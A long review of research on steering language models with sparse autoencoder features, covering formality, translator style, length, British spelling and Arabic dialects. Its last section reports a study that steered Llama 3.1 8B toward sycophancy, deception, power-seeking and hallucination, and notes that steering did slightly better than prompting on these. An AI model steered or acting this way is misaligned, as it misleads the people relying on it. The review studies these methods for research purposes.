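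The judge is only moderately reliable. Its scores correlated at 0.62 with human ratings of 120 completions, 30 in each of four languages. It did well in English and German but poorly in Russian. Two human raters also disagreed somewhat about formality, with a correlation of 0.81 in English and 0.62 in Hebrew. Rewording the judge's instructions changed most scores only slightly. The other five languages have no human ratings, and Kialy and colleagues warn that the judge may apply Western ideas of formality to languages such as Thai and Amharic.

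There is some evidence on whether steering changes only formality. Perplexity stayed stable within the chosen range of strengths, and about 90% of completions remained in the intended language. Most of the others switched to English, mainly under informal steering, so the direction seems to push somewhat toward English as well as informality. The model could continue the openings in any way, so the experiment could not test whether steering preserves an answer's meaning.

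The result was repeatable within this model. The nine shared features at layer 9 gave correlations between −0.62 and −0.64 in the three source languages, stronger than those at layer 20. The researchers also steered each source language with features that ranked in the top 20 for both other languages but not for that language, and found correlations from −0.63 to −0.77. Formality can therefore be changed through several different sets of features, not only the ten shared ones. Whether other models have similar features is unknown.

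### Imitating a translator

*Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026) tested a method that breaks an author's style into several aspects, and used formality, a single property, as a comparison case. On formality, the method had less of an advantage, and a model trained specifically for style transfer beat it on all three measures of style. These results do not come from SAE features.

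In *Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation Personalization*, Scalena, Sarti and colleagues (2026) applied SAE steering to this harder problem. They used novels in seven languages, each with two professional English translations, and tried to make a model translate like one of the two translators. To measure success, they trained classifiers to distinguish between the first translator, the second translator and ordinary machine translation. The classifiers averaged 86% accuracy, so the styles differ in ways software can detect.

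The steering method starts from 20 paragraphs by the target translator and 20 machine translations of the same paragraphs. The researchers recorded the active features at one layer. They then used mutual information to measure how much each feature's value reveals about whether the translator or the machine produced a paragraph, and kept the 40 most informative features. During translation, they moved these features towards their average values for the target translator, with a strength of 5, which raised some features and lowered others.

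They compared this with three prompts: one with no information about style, one with GPT-4o's description of the style, and one with the 20 example translations. They also tried a difference-in-means vector and ReFT, which learns a small change to the activations from the same 20 examples. The table shows the average probability that the classifier gave to the target translator.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
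|---|---|---|---|
| No information about style | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Description of the style | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| 20 examples in the prompt | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Difference-in-means vector | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| ReFT | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| 40 SAE features | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

SAE steering roughly tripled or quadrupled the score without lowering translation quality, as measured by the automatic metric Comet. It was the best method on the smallest model, but ReFT was slightly better on Gemma 2 9B and clearly better on Llama. The Llama result may understate what SAEs can do, because the researchers had an SAE for only one layer and could not choose the layer that best captured style. SAE steering was also faster than putting 20 examples in the prompt (25.1 tokens per second versus 16.8 on Gemma 2 9B).

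However, the absolute scores are low. Even with the best method, the classifier gave the target translator a probability of only 0.38. Some of the improvement came from making the translations sound more like a human translator's in general. On Llama, the classifier gave steered translations a combined probability of 0.59 for the two human translators, but only 0.31 of that was for the right one, so the translations resembled the wrong translator almost as much. The split was better on Gemma 2 9B, where the right translator received 0.33 out of 0.46.

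A style score is not enough on its own, because the strongest steering can score best even when it damages the text. Translation quality began to fall at a steering strength of about 10. At strengths of up to 150, the classifier rated the text in some languages as almost certainly human-translated, although most of it was nonsense.

Scalena and colleagues also found that steering and examples in the prompt affect the model in similar ways. They trained a simple classifier on the activations of models that had seen examples in the prompt, then applied it to steered activations. The classifier gave human style an average probability of 0.94 when steering had changed the output, and 0.07 when the output still read like machine translation. They suggest that the selected features act as a compressed summary of the examples. They did not identify what each feature represents, so we can't tell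 whether the method changes sentence length, vocabulary, formality or something else.

### Imitating an individual user

In *From Profiles to Steering Vectors*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to make Llama 3 8B write like particular users, based on five examples of each user's past writing. Their method, GLASS, adds two directions to the model's activations. The global direction, the only one that comes from an SAE, represents how the user writes in general. The local direction represents how they write in a particular kind of situation, and comes from contrasting the user's writing with text generated from other users' histories.

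GLASS was tested with 200 users on news headlines, titles of scientific papers, product reviews and Reddit posts. It was compared with prompts containing past texts, two forms of fine-tuning and three other steering methods. GPT-5 rated each output from 1 to 5 on several aspects of personalisation. The most relevant aspect here is style consistency, which covers tone, sentence structure, word choice and formality.

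| Style consistency, from 1 to 5 | Headlines | Paper titles | Reviews | Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| Best alternative | 2.18 | 2.34 | 2.22 | 2.12 |
| GLASS | 2.35 | 2.50 | 2.40 | 2.20 |

GLASS scored highest on all four tasks, but only by 0.08 to 0.18 points, and none of its scores passed the middle of the scale. It also did well on ROUGE, which measures how many words an output shares with the text the user wrote. On headlines, for example, it scored 0.164 on one version of ROUGE, compared with 0.152 for the best alternative and 0.131 without personalisation. Shared words can reflect content as well as style, so ROUGE is weaker evidence about style than the judge's ratings.

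It would be a mistake to conclude that GLASS finds features for a user's style. To build the global direction, it averages the values of all the SAE's features over the user's past texts and decodes the result. Because the decoder is linear, this is the same as averaging the rebuilt activations:

global direction = average of x̂ = average of x − average of e

The global direction is therefore the user's average activation without the reconstruction error e. It still includes the topics the user writes about and anything common to most English text.

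Removing the reconstruction error seems to help. On paper titles, the SAE-based direction scored 0.406 on ROUGE, compared with 0.383 for a direction made from the original activations and 0.388 for no personalisation. Chen and colleagues also report that SAE-based directions cope better when a user's past texts vary in topic or length. They argue that SAEs separate style from content, but their method never selects features for style, so it doesn't directly test whether any feature isolates it. They also report that performance drops a lot when they remove the global direction, which shows that the direction is useful but not that the SAE makes it useful.

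### Warm and encouraging tone

The closest work to a test of warmth is *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (2026), which uses an SAE to steer features related to emotion and study how emotion affects a model's behaviour. Whether an answer sounds warm to its reader is a different question, because a model steered towards joy might sound cheerful without being kind to someone who has made a mistake.

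In *Steered Generation via Gradient Descent on Sparse Features*, Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2025) steered feedback on computer code toward six levels of thinking, from remembering facts to evaluating and creating. They trained small SAEs inside one attention layer of Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model, and averaged the feature values for each level. They then adjusted all the features together, in small steps, to bring a piece of feedback closer to the average for the target level. They did not steer the feedback's warmth, though feedback on students' work would be a natural place to test encouragement.

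The levels were only partly distinct in the SAE's features. Assigning each piece of feedback to the level with the nearest average was correct at most 43% of the time, compared with 17% by chance. According to Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas, steering without the SAE more often produced feedback that mixed several levels. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026), a later paper with a similar method, also steers the cognitive level of feedback and finds that middle layers work best. Neither result shows whether a feature could make the feedback more encouraging.

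Researchers could properly test control of tone by writing the same corrections in a warm and a neutral tone, finding the features that differ, and steering with them on new student work. They would also need to check that the model still pointed out every error, because a feature for praise might make feedback sound warmer by making it less honest. Prompting a model to be friendlier can also make it less professional.

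### Answer length and conciseness

In the one direct test of length, *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, Xie (2025) steered Gemma-2-9B-IT with single features while asking it to answer in exactly one, two, three or four sentences. He found candidate features by comparing the most active features at the end of a prompt with and without the length instruction.

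The steered model always received the instruction as well, so the experiment measures whether a feature helps the model follow it. The two sets of prompts were adapted from ones that originally asked for "at least" or "less than" a certain number of sentences. The table shows the share of answers with exactly the right number of sentences, averaged over the four lengths.

| Condition | "At least" prompts | "Less than" prompts |
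|---|---|---|
| No instruction or steering | 7.0% | 2.8% |
| Instruction only | 60.5% | 69.3% |
| Instruction and feature 2967 | 62.2% | 74.4% |
| Instruction and feature 1377 | 63.4% | 67.0% |
| Instruction and feature 9214 | 62.2% | 67.6% |
| Instruction and feature 7056 | 60.5% | 66.5% |
| Instruction and difference-in-means vector | 63.4% | 71.6% |

Nearly all of the control came from the instruction. Feature 2967 was the only one that helped with both sets. Judging by the percentages, it corrected a net of about 3 answers out of 172 in the first set and 9 out of 176 in the second. The other three features made the model less accurate on the second set. Xie ran the experiment once, so differences this small could be due to chance.

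The features may not represent length. Features 2967 and 9214 were among the five most active whether the instruction was for one, two or three sentences, so they may respond to the presence of a length instruction rather than to the length requested. Feature 7056 has a label about health and science. The feature directions also had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with the difference-in-means vector for length, compared with 0.44 to 0.50 for letter case and JSON.

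Sentence count is also different from conciseness. One long sentence can be wordier than three short ones, and an answer can be short because it leaves out something important. A test of conciseness would compare the number of words in steered and unsteered answers that contain the same information, but no such test of an SAE feature seems to exist. *SAIF* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, a different team from Llama Scope's) comes closest. It used 15 features at once to steer models to summarise a text without being asked. An LLM judge assessed whether the output followed the instruction to summarise, not whether steering made an ordinary answer more concise.

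### One feature or a set?

One feature can be enough to control simple formatting. Xie also tested single features without any instruction in the prompt. The unsteered model never answered entirely in lower case or entirely in capitals, but it usually did when steered with one feature.

| Format | Instruction only | Best single feature | Difference-in-means vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lower case | 80.0% | 92.2% | 95.6% |
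| All capitals | 70.1% | 81.6% | 65.5% |

The labels gave little indication of these effects. One feature that produced lower case in 91% of answers is labelled as being about audio production, and the feature for capitals as being about rules in user agreements. These figures measure only whether the answer had the right format, not whether it was still a good answer. A single feature was less successful for JSON, at 43.9%, compared with 97.6% for the difference-in-means vector.

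One feature can also affect the language of an answer. Xie found that single features worked about as well as difference-in-means vectors in most of ten languages. *Qwen-Scope* reports a case study in which an English answer unexpectedly switched to Chinese. A feature for Chinese was highly active in that answer, and suppressing that feature alone restored the English.

*SAIF* appears to contradict this. When He and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B-IT with a single feature to make it translate into French, accuracy was zero, even when the feature fired on words about translation. Accuracy stayed near zero with fewer than five features, peaked at 15, and fell with more. With 15 features, about 25% of outputs were full translations and about 70% at least partly followed the instruction.

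Two differences could explain the conflict. Translating a sentence into French requires more than writing in French, because the model also has to preserve the meaning. Steering strength also differed. By default, *SAIF* adds each feature at its average activation, so 15 features generally steer the model much more strongly than one. A single feature might have worked better at a higher strength, but it might also have produced nonsense.

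Results for literary style are similarly mixed. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports single features that control some techniques in two models, including defamiliarisation (describing familiar things as if they were strange). Emotions required several features. In one case, turning one feature down and another up produced lyrical first-person writing, but turning down any single feature did not. The paper found no single feature for free indirect discourse, in which a narrator slips into a character's thoughts without saying so. It suggests that such techniques depend on the structure of a passage rather than on particular words.

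Successful steering of formality and personal style has used sets of features. The experiments on informal register used ten, those on translators used 40, and those on individual users used, in effect, all of them. This is unsurprising given the low recall of the slang features, each of which seems to capture only part of what makes language informal. But none of these studies compared its set with the best single feature at the same strength, so they show that a set is sufficient but not that it is necessary. A simple test for formality would be to steer with feature 35440 alone and then with all ten shared features.

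## Can British spelling or a dialect be isolated?

Several public SAEs have features that appear to represent British spellings, but no published study seems to have steered a model with one. The best dialect experiments are on Arabic and use individual neurons and difference-in-means vectors rather than SAE features. The closest evidence on SAE features is about whole languages such as French and Chinese, and some of it does not hold for English.

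### What "British English" includes

British texts tend to differ from American ones in four ways. They use different spellings ("colour", "organise"), different words ("lorry" for "truck") and slightly different grammar ("the team are playing well"). They are also more likely to be about Britain, and so to mention London or give prices in pounds. The subject of a text isn't part of the language variety, but all four differences often occur together in the text a model learns from.

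A feature that fires on British newspapers but not American ones could therefore track any of the four, or a mixture. SAE training may favour a mixture. The loss penalises active features, so if the four nearly always appear together, one feature for all of them incurs a smaller penalty than four separate ones.

British spelling also combines several properties, since "colour", "centre", "travelled" and "defence" follow different rules. Some British publishers prefer "organize", and Australians also write "colour". A dialect is even harder to define because it combines vocabulary, grammar and pronunciation and often has no standard spelling.

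### Features for British spelling

For each feature, the website Neuronpedia lists the tokens whose logits the decoder direction raises and lowers most, according to the logit lens. The table shows five features from GPT-2 small, an open model that OpenAI released in 2019, and from two Gemma 2 models.

| Model and position | Automatic label | Raises | Lowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, before the first layer | expressions of support or preference | colour, recognise, organise, humour | colored, defense, traveled, honor |
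| GPT-2 small, before the sixth layer | terms related to behavior or characteristics | Whilst, analyse, Firstly, colour | VIDEOS, Gott, Shot |
| Gemma 2 9B, after the first layer | references to color | colour, favour, honour | labor, color |
| Gemma 2 27B, after the 11th layer | recognises, utilise, organisations, travelled | not, Finally, französ | inconce, stren, your |
| Gemma 2 9B, after the 28th layer | British culture and lifestyle | UK, British, London, £ | Stearns, Potomac, coyotes |

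The first feature on Neuronpedia is the best evidence that different British spellings share a direction. It raises the scores of words ending in "-our" and "-ise" and lowers those of several kinds of American spelling. However, this SAE reads the activation before any layer has run, when it contains only the current token and its position, so the feature can respond to a British spelling but not to signs elsewhere in the text that the writer is British. GPT-2 also uses the same vectors to read tokens and to score possible next tokens, so at this early point the list of raised and lowered words may mostly show what the feature responds to, not what it would make the model write.

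A Neuronpedia user described the second feature as firing on UK spellings, with "ou" instead of "o" and "s" instead of "z". Its direction also favours "Whilst" and "Firstly", which are word choices, and "elaide", which is probably the end of "Adelaide". Turning the feature up might change vocabulary and subject as well as spelling.

The third feature seems too narrow. The ten tokens it raises most on Neuronpedia are all "-our" words, so it would probably fail a coverage test that included "centre" and "organise". The fourth feature's Neuronpedia label covers both "-ise" and the double "l" of "travelled", but the tokens it raises are unrelated to spelling. It may detect these spellings but have little effect on the output, like many of the features that Arad and colleagues found in early layers. However, the logit lens is only a rough guide this early in a model, because later layers can still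 transform the direction.

The fifth feature responds to Britain as a topic, and its top ten tokens on Neuronpedia include no British spellings. It fires on 2.3% of tokens, about 13 times as many as the "-our" feature. Anyone comparing British and American newspapers to find a British feature might well find this one first.

These examples also show that a spelling feature can be hard to find from its label. The language models that wrote most of the labels described the words' meaning and ignored their spelling, so they labelled a feature for the spelling "colour" as a feature for the concept of colour. A search for "British spelling" would match none of the five automatic labels in the table, although the user's description of the second feature would help to find that one.

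Some features represent a word regardless of its spelling. One in an early layer, also on Neuronpedia, raises "realisation" and "realization" by exactly the same amount. This is mildly encouraging, because a different feature could then represent the spelling.

Turning down one transcoder feature in Gemma 2 2B might also encourage British spelling. A transcoder is a relative of the SAE that predicts an MLP's output from its input. The feature lowers "colour", "centre", "labour" and "defence", although its label on Neuronpedia is about medical texts. It fires on 9.4% of tokens, so it could help to keep the model's spelling American. But it also raises fragments such as "fo" and "fa", and turning it down might have effects unrelated to spelling.

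### African American English and Arabic dialects

The public feature lists contain little on dialect. The closest match for African American English is a feature on Neuronpedia for "aks", a pronunciation of "ask". The feature also makes "akers", "aking" and "akable" more likely, which suggests it represents a string of letters rather than a dialect.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) computes a direction at each layer from matched inputs in African American and Standard American English, then adds the direction at the four layers that contribute most to the model's preference between the two dialects. The paper doesn't use sparse autoencoders, and its abbreviation "SAE" stands for Standard American English.

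*Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?* (Elozeiri, Abassy and colleagues, 2026) provides the most thorough evidence on dialect. Arabic models tend to answer in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety, even when the user writes in a dialect. The researchers tried two methods of correcting this in ALLaM-7B and Fanar-1-9B, both built for Arabic.

In the first method, the researchers looked for MLP neurons that are often active in at least one variety and rarely active in most others. They kept those in the top 5% for frequency and the top 1% for selectivity, then multiplied the activations of the target dialect's neurons by 2 in ALLaM and by 4 in Fanar. The second method uses a difference-in-means vector, calculated from up to 12,000 pairs of sentences with the same meaning, one in a dialect and one in Modern Standard Arabic. The researchers added this vector while the model generated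 the first 30 tokens.

The table shows the results for prompts written in the target dialect. The score is the probability that an answer is in dialect times the probability that it is in the target dialect, so the maximum is 1.

| Model | Dialect | Unsteered | Neurons | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | Egyptian | 0.306 | 0.468 | 0.512 |
| ALLaM | Moroccan | 0.168 | 0.308 | 0.310 |
| ALLaM | Saudi | 0.036 | 0.027 | 0.124 |
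| ALLaM | Syrian | 0.094 | 0.062 | 0.156 |
| Fanar | Egyptian | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.384 |
| Fanar | Moroccan | 0.025 | 0.070 | 0.410 |
| Fanar | Saudi | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.010 |
| Fanar | Syrian | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.044 |

Steering with neurons helped with Egyptian and Moroccan but did almost nothing for the other two dialects. When the prompt was in Modern Standard Arabic, the score fell to zero. The vector still produced some dialect from these prompts, with scores for Egyptian of 0.215 in ALLaM and 0.059 in Fanar. Elozeiri and colleagues explain the gap with a geometric comparison, in which the selected neurons cover only 5% to 21% of the dialect direction, so most of what distinguishes a dialect lies outside those neurons.

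Human annotators, two for each dialect, rated 7,200 answers. They confirmed that the vector made the answers more authentic and less like Modern Standard Arabic for every dialect in both models. For Moroccan in Fanar, however, they found the steered answers less fluent and less coherent, which the LLM judge did not detect.

These results don't show that SAE features would fail. A neuron is one unit inside one MLP, whereas a feature's decoder direction can point anywhere in the residual stream, so a single feature could in principle match the whole dialect direction. But if a dialect is a set of many partly independent habits, an SAE may well split it among many features. Modern Standard Arabic is formal and the dialects are conversational, so the dialect direction may also partly represent informality, which SAE features can already control in several languages.

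*Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) steered recordings from an American towards a British accent by changing SAE features in neural audio codecs, networks that compress sound into tokens. With every codec, this made a classifier less likely to identify the speaker as American. Higher steering strengths didn't consistently help, and with one codec they slightly reversed the effect. An accent is a property of sound, so this is only distant evidence about written text.

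### Features for whole languages

Whole languages are a more favourable case than dialects, since French and Chinese texts have few tokens in common. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for language features in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used translations of the same sentences into ten languages, which keeps the subject constant. Their score for feature i and language L is

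νᵢ = (average of fᵢ on text in L) − (average of fᵢ on text in the other nine languages)

In layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B, for example, feature 13788 has an average activation of 16.51 on Chinese, 4.69 on Japanese, 2.49 on Korean, 1.98 on Thai, and close to zero on the other six languages. The average over the nine other than Chinese is 1.10, so the feature's score for Chinese is about 15.4. It is clearly a feature for Chinese, though it also responds weakly to some other Asian languages.

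Deng and colleagues then removed the two highest-scoring features for a language by deleting the part of the activation that lies along each one's direction. If d is the direction scaled to length one, the new activation is

x′ = x − (d · x)d

Removing a language's features made the model much worse at predicting text in that language and mostly did not affect other languages. For French, removing the top two features together did more damage in some layers than the sum of removing each alone. Closely related languages were harder to separate. In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second-best French feature was also one of the top two for Spanish, and removing it harmed Spanish as well. British and American English are far closer to each other than French and Spanish are, so we should expect more overlap between their features.

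In another experiment, Deng and colleagues replaced the final noun of a sentence with its translation into another language. The Spanish feature fired more strongly on a French or Korean noun after Spanish words than on the same noun alone, so a feature can track the language of the surrounding text. A British feature of this kind would stay active on words that both countries spell the same way, and might be more useful for steering than one that fires only on "colour". Deng and colleagues also tried adding a steering vector only on tokens where the feature for the original language was active. They report better control over the output language than with the vector alone.

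LangFIR, the method by Wong and colleagues, needs text in only one language. It starts with about 100 sentences in the target language and generates a sequence of random tokens of similar length for each. In their main analysis, the researchers keep the features that fire in every real sentence, then discard any that also fire in every random sequence. This removes features for punctuation, spaces and other general patterns.

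In Llama 3.1 8B, this removed nearly all the candidates and usually left fewer than five features per language. The strongest features for Portuguese, German, Polish and Chinese each fired strongly on their own language and hardly at all on the others. The strongest English feature barely fired even on English.

To test steering, the researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B and two small Gemma 3 models to translate English sentences into an unnamed "target language", so only the steering determined the output language. The score multiplied the share of answers in the right language by BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. Averaged over twelve languages and three datasets, LangFIR scored highest on all three models. Its score was up to 4.7 times that of the best alternative that also used text in one language.

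LangFIR would need changes to find British spelling. Random tokens help remove features unrelated to language, but not features for English in general. The same sentences in American spelling would be a better comparison. LangFIR would also have to drop the rule that a feature must fire in every sentence. Many British sentences contain no distinctively British spelling, so even a feature that fired perfectly on "colour" and "centre" would fail.

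### American English as the default

British English is also at a disadvantage because American forms are more common in training data. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) follows 1,813 pairs of American and British forms from training data to finished answers. American spellings accounted for 73% to 87% of usage in six large training corpora, and American vocabulary for 61% to 75%. All 21 datasets the paper checked for later training, such as chat examples and human preferences, also favoured American forms, which made up 76% of the 28.9 million occurrences.

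Nayeem and Rafiei found that British spellings needed about 3% to 5% more tokens than American ones in eight of nine tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. They also compared sentences that differed only in the regional form and had the same number of tokens. All ten models they tested assigned a lower probability to the British version, and the gap was larger after chat training than before it.

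They then asked ten models, all released by early 2025, to answer questions in about 50 words, and classified each answer as American or British. The table shows the results for five of the models on factual questions.

| Model | Classified as American when asked for English | Classified as American when asked for British English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.0% | 45.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.7% | 42.3% |
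| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 47.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 69.3% | 45.7% |
| StableLM 2 1.6B | 74.0% | 69.7% |

The classifier, DIALIGN, compares how often short phrases occur in American and British books. It was 93% accurate on news articles, but it labels every answer American or British, even one with no distinctive words, so some of the "American" answers to the British prompt may be neutral. Models have similar defaults in other languages. According to *ALBA* (2026), a benchmark for European Portuguese, it is hard to get output free of Brazilian influence even with a European Portuguese prompt.

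British spellings are less common than American ones but not rare, so an SAE can plausibly learn a feature for them. It is more likely to miss dialects that seldom appear in writing. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that SAEs trained only on English represent the rarer features of other languages weakly or not at all. An SAE trained mostly on American text could have a similar problem with an English dialect.

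Steering might change spelling in only one direction. If a model represents only departures from a default of American spelling, it may have a feature for British spelling but none for American. Turning the British feature up could then change the spelling, but turning it down would do little because the answer would already use American spelling. This is a conjecture, but it would fit the weakness of the English features that LangFIR found.

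American forms are more dominant in the chat version of a model than in the base version, so a steering strength chosen on the base model may be too weak for the chat version. Unsteered answers already contain some British forms, so a few instances of "colour" after steering don't show that it worked unless they are compared with a count from before.

### A proposed test for a British-spelling feature

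The following design would separate spelling from the other parts of British English. No one appears to have carried it out. It begins with matched texts in four groups:

| | American spelling | British spelling |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral subject | The color of the sauce depends on the flavor. | The colour of the sauce depends on the flavour. |
| About Britain | The color of London buses is a local favorite. | The colour of London buses is a local favourite. |

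Let a₀ and a₁ be a feature's average activation on the two American-spelled groups, neutral and about Britain, and let b₀ and b₁ be the same for British spelling. Two numbers then summarise what the feature responds to:

spelling effect = ½[(b₀ − a₀) + (b₁ − a₁)]

subject effect = ½[(a₁ − a₀) + (b₁ − b₀)]

A feature for British spelling should have a large spelling effect and a subject effect near zero. The feature for British culture in Gemma 2 9B would probably show the reverse. The texts about Britain in American spelling are the most important, because ordinary British writing contains too few of them to distinguish a spelling feature from a culture feature.

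Nayeem and Rafiei's pairs could supply most of the words. Researchers should choose features using some spelling rules, such as "-our" and "-ise", and test them on others, such as "-re" and the double "l". Pairs that differ only in vocabulary, like "truck" and "lorry", would show whether the features cover British English more widely. Testing the features on misspelled words, such as "colur", would show whether they respond to unusual spellings in general. Measuring activation on both the changed word and the words after it would also help, since a feature that tracks context may respond only later.

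In the second stage, researchers would steer the model at several strengths while it writes on neutral subjects, using prompts that contain no words with regional spellings. Before and after steering, they would measure the share of British forms among words that have two spellings, the same share for vocabulary, and the number of references to Britain. DIALIGN would not be enough by itself because it combines spelling with vocabulary and ignores phrases that contain names, so it would not detect a feature that made the model mention London in every answer.

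| What changes when the feature is turned up | What the feature probably represents |
|---|---|
| "Color" becomes "colour", but "center" and "organize" stay | One spelling rule |
| All kinds of spelling change, and little else does | British spelling |
| "Truck" also becomes "lorry" | British English |
| London and pounds appear, but spellings stay American | Britain as a subject |

Free writing makes it hard to see exactly what steering has changed, so the model should also copy passages that are written in American spelling. Ideally, only the spellings would change. Failure on this task would be weaker evidence against a feature than failure in free writing, because the passage itself makes the model more likely to use American spellings.

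Two comparisons would make the result easier to interpret. Steering with random features at the same strengths would be a control, as it was for formality. Steering with a difference-in-means vector from the same matched texts would show whether the model has a usable direction for spelling. If the vector worked and no feature did, the SAE probably missed the direction or split it among several features.

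## Is style easier to steer than complex behaviour?

Published results do not show that style is easier to steer than complex behaviour. In the broadest comparison, steering worked well for some formatting cues and badly for others. Single SAE features can also control several complex behaviours, including a general tendency to give malicious answers. But no published study seems to have compared the two using features from the same autoencoder, chosen in the same way and scored on the same scale, so we have to compare results from studies that differ in all of these respects.

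### Fifty behaviours in one model

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (revised and renamed *What Can We Actually Steer?* in January 2026), Bas and Novak (2025) tried to steer Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours. They used difference-in-means vectors rather than SAE features, so their results show whether a property has a usable direction in the model, but are only indirect evidence of whether an SAE would have a feature for it.

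The behaviours fall into five categories:

- Style cues are formatting habits such as double spacing, capital letters and em dashes.
- Persona archetypes are types of people, such as pirates, vegans and athletes.
- Personality traits are the five dimensions that psychologists commonly use, including extraversion and neuroticism.
- Misalignment behaviours include sycophancy, deception, power-seeking and hallucination (making up facts).
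- Public figures include Marie Curie and Albert Einstein.

For each behaviour, the researchers wrote five prompts to bring it out and five to bring out the opposite or something neutral. They combined each prompt with 20 questions and took the difference between the two sets' average activations at layer 15. They then added this difference vector at strengths from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100 on how clearly they showed the behaviour, how coherent they were and how relevant to the question.

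As steering strength increased, the behaviour score typically rose to a peak and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. Style cues and personas reached the highest peaks, at modest strengths. Personality traits and misalignment behaviours peaked lower and declined sooner, and public figures did worst. This supports the claim that style is easier to steer, although personas did about as well as formatting.

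However, results varied widely across style cues. Double spacing worked, but capital letters often scored below the prompting baseline. The method may explain this, since Xie's best single SAE feature made a different model answer entirely in capitals 82% of the time.

Bas and Novak also compared steering with a prompt that began with "You are", followed by a description and the question. The table shows average behaviour scores for the four categories other than style cues.

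| Category | Peak when strength varies | Average with steering | Average with a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | lower | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment behaviours | lower | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes | among the highest | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | lowest | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Complex behaviours do better here. Steering slightly beat prompting on personality and misalignment, but did far worse than prompting on personas, which had reached some of the highest peak scores.

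### How both findings can hold

A peak is the best score at any strength, whereas an average depends on the strengths that went into it. Bas and Novak do not state which strengths they used for the averages. They can't have used the best strength for each behaviour in the same experiment, because the averages would then rank the categories in the same order as the peaks. An example with invented scores shows how the order can change:

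| Strength | Personality trait | Persona |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 | 67 |
| 2 | 80 | 85 |
| 3 | 60 | 95 |

The persona has a higher peak than the personality trait, 95 against 91, but at strength 1 the trait looks much easier to steer.

The comparison with prompting also depends on how well the prompt works. "You are a pirate" is a natural instruction, and prompts for personas already scored 88.7, which leaves little room for steering to do better. Prompts for misalignment scored only 69.4, perhaps because safety training makes a model resist instructions to deceive or manipulate. Steering could therefore beat prompting on deception even if it is worse at producing deception than double spacing.

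The misalignment scores may also overstate how well steering works. The largest gain was for hallucination, which steering raised by more than 60 points relative to prompting. But steering also lowered average relevance from about 80 with prompts to 44.0, and coherence from about 88 to 49.3. A model that gives less relevant and coherent answers will probably say more false things, and a judge could count these as successful steering towards hallucination. The scores also measure only whether steering can make a model invent facts, which is easier than stopping it from doing so.

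Bas and Novak argue instead that steering can strengthen a disposition but can't supply knowledge, such as the facts of Marie Curie's life. This explanation fits the poor results for public figures better than it fits the results for personas, which peaked as high as formatting even though playing a pirate also requires a particular vocabulary.

They also could not predict which behaviours would be easy to steer. The distance between the positive and negative examples barely correlated with the steering score (−0.045). They used only one model and one layer, and they warn that an LLM judge may score exaggerated answers higher than subtle ones.

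None of the style cues described in the study concerns formality, warmth or dialect. Some of the other categories are closer to style in that sense, since a pirate persona depends heavily on word choice and dialect, and extraversion affects tone. The study therefore can't settle whether style in general is easier to steer than complex behaviour.

### An adapter that learns which features to steer

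*The Anatomy of Alignment* (Ferrao, van der Lende et al., 2025) used SAE features and found that style features had far more influence than features for safety or honesty. However, it studied what a model learns from preference data, which consists of pairs of answers with one marked as better.

They added a small network, called an adapter, at one layer of the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The adapter reads the activation x and decides how much to change each SAE feature:

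v = sign(W_a x + b_a) × ReLU(|W_a x + b_a| − τ)

x′ = x + v₁d₁ + v₂d₂ + … + v_M d_M

W_a and b_a are learned weights and offsets, and vᵢ is the steering strength for feature i. The learned thresholds τ keep most of these strengths at zero, so the adapter changed an average of 95 features per token in the 2B model and 58 in the 9B model. The rest of the model stayed fixed.

The researchers trained the adapter with a method called SimPO. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ to the same prompt, its loss is

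L = −log σ((β/|y⁺|) log p(y⁺) − (β/|y⁻|) log p(y⁻) − γ)

Here p(y) is the probability that the steered model gives to answer y, |y| is the answer's length in tokens, σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β and γ are fixed settings. The loss is low when the preferred answer is more probable per token than the rejected one by a clear margin. The loss has no separate term for whether answers are true or well written.

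An automated classifier then sorted the features by their labels. "Alignment features" had labels about ethics, safety or honesty, and "style features" had labels about Markdown, lists or punctuation. Compared with the unsteered model, the adapter increased style features' share of active features by 155% in the 2B model and 256% in the 9B model, and reduced alignment features' share by 44% and 54% respectively.

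To measure how much the adapter relied on each category, the researchers set its output for those features to zero and recalculated the loss.

| Model | Features switched off | Number | Loss | Increase per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | none | 0 | 2.58 | |
| Gemma 2 2B | alignment | 11,143 | 2.63 | 0.0000045 |
| Gemma 2 2B | style | 15,391 | 5.12 | 0.000165 |
| Gemma 2 9B | none | 0 | 2.46 | |
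| Gemma 2 9B | alignment | 2,920 | 2.67 | 0.000072 |
| Gemma 2 9B | style | 1,889 | 3.21 | 0.000397 |

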